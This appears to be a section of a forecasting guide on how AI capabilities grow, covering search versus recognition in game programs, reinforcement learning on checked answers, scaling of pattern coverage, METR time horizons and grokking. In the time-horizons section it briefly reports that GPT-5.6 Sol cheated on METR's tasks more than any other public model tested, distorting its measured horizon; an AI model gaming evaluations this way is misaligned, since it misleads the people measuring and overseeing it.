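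- Small samples can create false differences or hide real ones. If a model makes illegal moves on half of 500 boards, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 30 boards it is about 18.

Because of these faults, a forecaster should run a familiarity test in several formats with generous limits, and check a sample of the failures by hand. If the gap between common and unfamiliar cases disappears when the format changes, it was not good evidence of missing skill. If the gap remains after the forecaster matches the cases for difficulty and gives the model time to reason, the forecaster should expect the model to do worse on real tasks that contain many unfamiliar cases.

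## Finding out what search and reasoning add to recognition

Extra reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's moves on random chess boards, but the scores alone could not show how it did so. Game-playing programs are easier to study because recognition and look-ahead search are separate parts and researchers can switch the search off.

### A Go program with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses the network to search through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares the full program with the network alone, which always played the move it rated most probable. The table also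 includes three earlier programs, all of which used search.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network was almost as strong as a program that had beaten a professional. Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 Elo points to its rating. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Ratings are unreliable across such a large gap, but search clearly added far more here than extra time per move seems to add for a chess grandmaster.

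The search itself depends on recognition. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average result the search has found so far after that move, *P* is the probability the network assigned to it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries moves with a high *P* early. If a move keeps leading to poor positions, its *Q* stays low and its bonus *U* shrinks, so the search tries other moves. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program updates *Q* for every move that led there. Better recognition therefore improves both the choice of lines to search and the evaluation of the positions they reach, as in Gobet's model of human players.

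### Turning calculation into recognition

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these trials for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The program recorded π, the share of trials that each move received, and *z*, the eventual winner. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where *v* is the network's prediction of the winner, *p* is its probability for each move, and the sum runs over all moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages very large weights.) The expression is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly and its move probabilities match the results of the search.

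Suppose the network gives a strong sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search uses 80% of its trials on it. Training pushes the network's figure from 5% towards 80%. When a similar position comes up again, the network recognises the sacrifice without the program having to calculate it, so the search can focus on what happens afterwards. The program "becomes its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017), as the better search produces better examples for the next round of training.

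After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The ratings in the table are for a larger version that trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of starting training. AlphaGo Zero also came to favor some corner sequences that no professional had known. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi with a program called AlphaZero.

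AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn about ladders, which are among the first things people learn in Go. A ladder is a series of forced moves that may run across the whole board. Beginners can follow one step by step, whereas a network has to predict the result from the positions of distant stones. Here, a simple procedure may be much easier to learn than the patterns that would replace it.

If a developer trains a new model on the results of an older model's expensive search, the new model may get similar results quickly and cheaply. A forecaster should therefore test current models with far more computing power than an ordinary user would pay for, because this may show what later models can do at normal cost.

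### Look-ahead inside a network

A network trained on search results might also learn to look ahead by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess the same way as AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

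From 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The network has to choose only the knight move, so the researchers asked whether it also used information about the later rook move. Three experiments suggest that it does:

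- They replaced the network's internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the third half-move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the remaining squares, apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, gave a fall to only about 37%.
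- They cut a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component had much less effect.
- They trained a simple classifier to read the network's internal values. It identified the best third half-move with 92% accuracy.

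This is strong evidence that the network uses look-ahead on these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles and 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the chosen puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

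The network can also consider more than one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that disrupting the squares involved in one good line often made the network choose another. The paper also found faint traces of the seventh half-move and large differences between types of position.

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer and the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still there in these puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When they weakened the network's preference for safe moves,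 it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The preference presumably helps in most games, since the final layers greatly increase the network's overall strength.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. The network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and ranked another move higher, apparently because it gave too much weight to defence.

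Sandmann and colleagues found that the full program recovers the lost solutions if it has enough time to search. A model's wrong first answer is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability. The ability may be present but overridden, and search or longer reasoning can reveal it.

### Whether look-ahead on familiar tactics is only recognition

Strong chess players can see a familiar checkmate several moves deep without calculating it. Some critics argue that Leela's network may be doing the same. If its training included many knight sacrifices followed by a rook checkmate, it could store the whole sequence as one pattern, so its internal values would contain the third move without any look-ahead. On this view, true look-ahead must also work on combinations the player has never seen. Nearly all long combinations are new, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with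 length.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one network both to choose the best move and to report whether a forced checkmate exists. They would remove one kind of checkmate from the examples for the second task but keep it in those for the first, so the network would still learn the right moves. If the network can look ahead, it should be able to follow those moves to the end and report the checkmate, but if it only associates patterns with answers, it should miss the checkmate.

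Defenders of the look-ahead interpretation reply that there is no sharp line between recognition and search. Suppose the training games include a rook checkmate on h4 that a bishop can block. One network might recognise the block only on h4, another anywhere on that column, and a third for any rook checkmate on the board. A more general network might also block attacks on a queen, and the most general would carry out a search that works in any position. The result of the experiment would depend on how broad a group of checkmates the researchers removed and how much of the network the two tasks shared.

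The critics are right that the puzzle results cannot show how well the network would handle new kinds of combination. But a forecaster does not have to settle what counts as look-ahead. How far the skill extends beyond familiar cases matters more, and the proposed experiment would measure that. For some networks, it may not extend very far. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the grandmaster-level network that plays without search drops closer to amateur level in Chess960.

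### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic in language models is another example of a skill between memorising cases and following a full procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models answered short questions such as 226 − 68 without writing any working. Most of the calculation depended on about 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the units there. The paper matched 91% of these units to simple rules. One unit, for example, responded when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to output a number in that range.

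Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise each sum. A memorised table for two numbers up to 1,000 would need about a million entries for each operation, whereas each partial rule helps with thousands of sums. The skill is therefore broader than Ann's but less reliable than Ben's. The model will make mistakes where the rules overlap too little to single out one answer, and the method is not guaranteed to work on longer numbers. These models had no special training in arithmetic and had to answer without reasoning first. As the multiplication experiments showed, a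 network that practises with worked solutions can learn something much closer to a procedure.

### What written reasoning makes possible

Reasoning tokens let a model keep track of facts that do not appear in its final answer. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, proved how much this can help in an artificial language. One version of the language is like a family tree in which each person has one of three colours, and no child has the same colour as its parent. If everyone has four children, the sixth generation of descendants has 4,096 members. The model's answer has to list their colours in order, without listing their ancestors.

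The hidden ancestors make this hard. If four siblings had all three colours between them, for example, no colour would be left for their parent. Similar conflicts can arise many generations back, between cousins who are far apart in the list. When families are large compared with the number of colours, a model that can access only a limited stretch of its recent output will almost certainly produce an impossible list. To avoid this without notes, it needs access to an amount of text proportional to the list's length. A model that can keep notes needs to store only the current line of ancestors and its place in the tree, which in this example means about six colours instead of thousands.

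Gaitonde and colleagues confirmed both results with trained networks. They invented the language and included suitable notes in the training data, so the experiments do not show that a model would learn to write the right notes by itself. But computer programs and long plans also have distant parts that must agree, and writing down intermediate conclusions should help a model with them for the same reason.

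### Training on checked answers

Developers teach models to reason well partly by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, each solution then gets an advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

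Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so rare successes have a strong effect.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from often give it no signal. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight.

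Like AlphaGo Zero, the model tries many paths and then learns to take the successful ones directly. But every game of Go has a winner, so self-play always gives even a beginner something to learn from.

### Whether this training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them better at using the ones they have. The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a given problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

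The table gives an invented example with 100 problems. Before training, the model has a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 99 |
| After training | 63 | 70 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve fewer problems overall. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters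 solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. For 25 very hard questions that the original model had answered correctly at least once, Yue and colleagues read its solutions and found valid reasoning for 24. Programs are even harder to get right by luck, because they have to pass a set of tests. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve. When a smaller model instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions, it did better at every number of attempts.

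Wen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion later in 2025. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that they counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and that on this measure training did extend what models could solve. The stricter measure could change the comparison if untrained models reach the right answer by faulty reasoning more often than trained ones. Yue and colleagues' checks suggest that the difference is small, but the checks covered few problems.

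Other researchers have tested whether models can combine skills they already have. The results are mixed, but training on combinations seems to help:

- In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that trained models could handle more numbers and new structures of calculation. Some deep, lopsided structures remained difficult.
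- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in the smallest model and from 58% to 78% in the largest.
- *OMEGA* (2025) trained a model on separate skills. It learned them well, adding nearly 70 percentage points on one kind of geometry problem, but gained less on problems that combined them. When problems needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

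An experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, helps to explain the disagreement. They gave a small model arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers, so it could not rely on what it already knew. They showed it how to solve problems of two to five steps by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%. Models that had seen both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. They also became better at carrying out long calculations. But no model invented a method it had not seen.

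The difficulty of the practice problems also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found true gains only on tasks at the edge of what the model could do, and only if earlier training had left room for improvement. Cai and colleagues looked for that edge by giving models 256 attempts at each problem. In each of three rounds, they supplied a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

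Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose between methods and combine them in new ways, but seldom teaches a small model a basic method it has never encountered. Training can still give a model what is, for practical purposes, a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10³⁰, so no realistic number of attempts would succeed. If training raises the chance to 99% per step, the model completes the proof 37% of the time.

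These results may not apply to the best models. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' had 1.5 billion. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would change their result.

### New mathematics and unpublished physics

In 2026, much stronger models solved problems whose answers nobody knew. They could not have recalled these solutions from their training data, so the solutions are better evidence than almost any benchmark that models can go beyond known cases.

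In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

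By July, the Anthropic model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It states that if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can reverse it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something must therefore have narrowed the search to promising candidates, much as AlphaGo Zero's network narrows its search to promising moves in Go.

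The clearest evidence of a new method is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI produced with AI in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This does not contradict the experiments on small models, because a construction can be new to specialists and still consist of familiar steps. But it does show that a model can do something original without new basic steps.

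Famous successes do not show how often a model fails. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and solves ten, the public may hear only about the ten. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) measured GPT-6 Astra's success rate on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, and with 50 problems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and the model solved them for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors.

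The physics problems were new, but the methods for solving them may not have been. The problems were also well defined, so the model did not have to decide which question to ask or which effects to ignore. The result is strong evidence that a model can reliably apply advanced methods to new cases. The mathematical proofs are better evidence that a model can sometimes find new methods.

### Fields without cheap checking

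All of these successes come from fields with fixed rules, where people or programs can check a result without waiting for an experiment. Such checks also help after training, because a model can use them to discard its wrong attempts at a new problem. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that AI has made it very easy to propose solutions, so progress now depends more on finding out which ones work.

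If each proposal works with probability *p*, someone who tests them one at a time will need 1/*p* tests on average to find one that works. The table assumes that a computer check takes a minute and a laboratory test takes two weeks.

| Chance that a proposal works | Average number of tests | Time with computer checks | Time with laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Nearly 4 years |
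| 90% | 1.1 | About a minute | Just over 2 weeks |

A model that is usually wrong may still be very useful if its proposals can be checked quickly. When checking is slow, its usefulness depends almost entirely on how often its first proposal is right. A laboratory can save time by running tests in parallel, but it still has to pay for each one.

The mathematical results don't show whether accuracy on first attempts carries over from fields where answers are easy to check to fields where they aren't. The physics result is encouraging for model developers, but physicists can test a calculation against known special cases, and biologists have fewer such checks for an experiment. Slow checking also doesn't guarantee that AI models will stay behind human experts in a field. Models overtook expert human persuaders even though measuring persuasion requires human participants.

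A forecaster can estimate how much a model's results depend on checking by giving it the same tasks in four ways. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One immediate answer | 10% |
| One answer after long reasoning | 40% |
| 100 attempts, and the model chooses which to submit | 50% |
| 100 attempts, and an automatic check chooses | 85% |

In this example, reasoning adds 30 percentage points. Making a hundred attempts adds another 10 if the model has to choose between them, or 45 if it has a reliable check. A forecaster predicting performance in a field where checking takes weeks should therefore start from 50%, not 85%. The 10% for immediate answers is only a rough measure of recognition, because a network may look ahead without writing anything, as Leela's does.

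To score the first three conditions, the forecaster needs to know the right answers in advance. In a slow field, those answers have to come from results that laboratories have obtained but not yet published, which will usually limit the test to a few dozen tasks.

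## Calculating when steady learning produces a sudden jump

A model can learn steadily for years and still appear to gain an ability suddenly. This is most likely on long tasks, where a single mistake can ruin the result. If the model's skill depends mainly on stored patterns, a forecaster can estimate when the jump will come. The estimate starts from coverage, the share of situations in a task that the stored patterns handle correctly. The remaining situations are called misses.

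### How coverage grows

A few patterns are very common and most are rare. Suppose the *k*-th most common pattern accounts for a share *c* / *k*^(1+*a*) of all cases, where *a* sets how quickly patterns become rarer and *c* makes the shares add up to 100%. With *a* = 0.5, the most common pattern accounts for 38% of cases, and the hundredth most common accounts for a thousandth of that.

A model that learns the commonest patterns first will, after *n* of them, miss only the cases that belong to rarer ones. Adding up those cases gives approximately

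share missed = ∫ *c* / *x*^(1+*a*) d*x* (from *n* to infinity) = (*c* / *a*) / *n*^*a*.

With *a* = 0.5, the share missed falls with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many patterns.

It takes an even larger increase in training data. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a pattern to learn it. In a training set of *D* examples, the *n*-th pattern appears about *Dc* / *n*^(1+*a*) times, and the rarest pattern the model can learn is the one for which this number equals τ. The size of the store is therefore proportional to *D*^(1/(1+*a*)), and

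share missed ∝ 1 / *D*^(*a*/(1+*a*)).

With *a* = 0.5, misses fall with the cube root of the data, so halving them takes eight times as much.

This derivation comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). They wanted to explain why a language model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, although some abilities appear abruptly. They call the units of learning quanta, which can be facts, algorithms or any other basic skills that a model either has or lacks. Quanta therefore include more than stored patterns.

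The result depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 1, halving the misses takes twice as many patterns and four times as much data. If *a* is 0.25, it takes 16 times as many patterns and 32 times as much data. When *a* is close to zero, coverage rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the store, as recall did in the chess simulations. A forecaster can estimate *a* by counting how often different patterns occur in a field's records, or by measuring how fast misses fall as a model's training data grows.

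### Tests of the derivation

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The positions differed between subtasks, and the subtasks' frequencies followed the assumed law with *a* = 0.4. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average error fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

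Real language shows this pattern less clearly. In the Pythia family of language models, error on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but error on most words fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. Average error fell so slowly that halving it would take about 4,200 times as many parameters, although the largest model did not fit the trend. Average error on all text is therefore a poor substitute for the miss rate in the field of interest.

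Later work supports the assumption about frequencies. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted the positions in games that AlphaZero programs played at Connect Four and Pentago, and found that a position's frequency fell with its rank as a power law. This does not show that networks learn patterns in order of frequency. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills, and uses the theory to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

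*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how error falls with model size, but that error usually falls faster with training steps than the theory predicts. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network starts learning each skill once it has finished the previous one. With *a* = 0.5, halving misses would take four times as many training steps under the Domino model and eight times as many under Michaud and colleagues' version. A forecaster who relies on the original version may therefore underestimate the speed of progress.

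### A task with thirty steps

End-to-end success means completing every step of a long task. As in long multiplication, if a model misses a share *m* of steps and the steps are independent, it gets all *N* right with probability (1 − *m*)^*N*. The table applies this to a 30-step task, with *a* = 0.5 and ten examples needed to learn each pattern. A real field would probably need far more patterns, but the proportions would be the same.

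| Misses per step | Patterns learned | Training examples | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 12,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 235 | 94,000 | 21% |
| 2.5% | 940 | 750,000 | 47% |
| 1.25% | 3,750 | 6 million | 69% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of steps the model gets right rises by less than nine percentage points, while its success rate on the whole task rises by 64.

Suppose misses per step halve every six months, from 20% to 10% between the forecaster's first two tests. The model would complete the task 0.1% of the time in the first test and 4% in the second. A straight line through those results predicts 12% a year later, but the true figure would be 47%. The line would not reach 47% for about another four years. The actual result would look like a large jump, although it lies exactly on the trend in misses. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by fitting the trend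 to misses per step and converting the prediction into end-to-end success.

For small *m*, the success rate is close to e^(−*Nm*), where *Nm* is the average number of misses per attempt. As the miss rate falls by equal proportions, success rises fastest when this average is one, which gives a success rate of about 37%. A 30-step task reaches this point when the model misses 3.3% of steps. A 300-step task reaches it at 0.33%, which with *a* = 0.5 requires 100 times as many patterns and 1,000 times as much data. Success on longer tasks therefore rises later, but the rise takes about as many halvings of the miss rate as it does on short tasks.

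### When steps are uneven or the model can retry

Real tasks seldom consist of independent, equally difficult steps that each allow only one try. The next table keeps the average miss rate at 10% per step over 30 steps and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, equal difficulty, no retries | 4% |
| No misses in half of all tasks, 20% per step in the other half | 50% |
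| The model notices half of its misses and retries those steps once | 18% |
| The model notices every miss and retries those steps once | 74% |
| 100 independent attempts at the whole task, with one success enough | 99% |

Retries help most with slips. Ben can check a product and correct it, but Ann gains nothing by trying again to recall one she never memorised. Likewise, a model that lacks a pattern will probably fail again unless it finds another way to solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A model that improved at this could become much better at long tasks without learning any new patterns.

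A model's average accuracy per step can hide a coming jump when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a task has 30 steps, and a model fails 1% of the time on each of 29 steps and 90% of the time on the other. Its average accuracy is 96%. If every step had that accuracy, the model would complete the whole task about 30% of the time, but it actually completes it 7% of the time. If it then learns the hard step as well as the others, its average accuracy rises only to 99%, while its success rate on the whole task rises to 74%. A forecaster should therefore record failures separately for each kind of step and look for the kind with the highest failure rate.

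### From steps to hours

METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, gives a model several attempts and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. The human times are for someone new to the project, so a person who already knew the code would often be faster.

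The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained the fall in success with a constant failure rate. If every minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the 30-step calculation in units of time. If each step takes a person ten minutes, a model that misses 10% of steps has a horizon of 66 minutes, and one that misses 5% has a horizon of 135. Halving the misses roughly doubles the horizon. With *a* = 0.5, each doubling of the horizon would take about eight times the data if nothing else improved.

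Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds four times out of five, will be about a third of the 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. Later analyses fitted curves in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and in 2026 Ord accepted that the rate was probably not constant.

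However, differences between tasks can produce the same curve even when the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It would complete 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a model that completed 58% of one-hour tasks would complete only 34% of two-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall. This happens because almost all the successes at two hours come from the easier tasks.

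Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually was in Kwa and colleagues' data, the curve is consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More measurements of the same kind cannot determine which of these is true.

Repeated attempts at the same task also show that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty for a model. According to METR, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, two attempts at the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if all the tasks were equally hard.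 A forecaster should therefore test tasks close to the one of concern and not rely on length alone.

Short tasks may also overstate how reliably a model completes each step. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same opening steps in a short series and in one twice as long. Accuracy was lower in the longer series every time. The longer series also needed longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to be the largest single cause of the drop. The task was artificial, but the result is direct evidence against assuming that a step is equally hard wherever it appears. A forecaster can check for this effect by scoring models at fixed points within long tasks.

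### The latest time horizons

The longest horizons have grown from about two hours in mid-2025 to roughly a working week, but the recent figures are very uncertain.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Very few tasks this long |
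| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | Treatment of cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Limited to the kinds of task tested |

The figures for the two Opus models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to the median by early March.

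METR's older task set had too few long tasks to measure the newest models. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

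In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing this update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If misses per step halve at the same pace, success on the 30-step task would rise from 4% to 69% in about 11 months. At the seven-month doubling time Ord assumed in 2025, the same rise would take 21 months.

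The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

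Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Forecasters should be careful about fitting one trend through both periods.

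They should also be careful about inferring a jump from a single new result. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the latest pace. A measure this imprecise could easily miss a seven-month lead over the trend, and it could also show one where none exists.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even on coding and research tasks, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A horizon of a working week on METR's tasks may therefore correspond to only a few hours in a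 real workplace.

### When a network discovers a procedure

An ability can appear suddenly as a network steadily stores more patterns. It can also appear suddenly when, during training, the network learns a procedure that handles all the remaining cases at once. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, with no new data, becomes accurate on cases it has never seen.

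Researchers often study grokking with clock arithmetic. On a clock with 97 hours, there are 9,409 ways to add two numbers. A network trained on 30% of these sums may soon get all of them right while doing little better than chance on the rest. After a long delay, its accuracy on the rest rises to nearly 100%, so in effect it has gone from being like Ann to being like Ben.

The frequency calculation cannot predict this change, because the network has not seen any more examples. If one commercial model finished training before such a change and its successor finished after it, outsiders would see a jump between the two. Performance on a long task could improve sharply if the new procedure solved the one step that had been preventing success.

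The relevant structure can form inside a network while its score stays flat, so it may be possible to forecast a new ability from internal measurements. Howe (2026) attempts this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. In 466 grokking runs, the best forecast combining several measurements typically gave 10,400 training steps of warning, or 60% of the delay before the network generalised. But the forecast gave no useful warning when changes to the training method altered the delay. A simpler probe of what the network had learned kept working, although it also raised false alarms in some settings.

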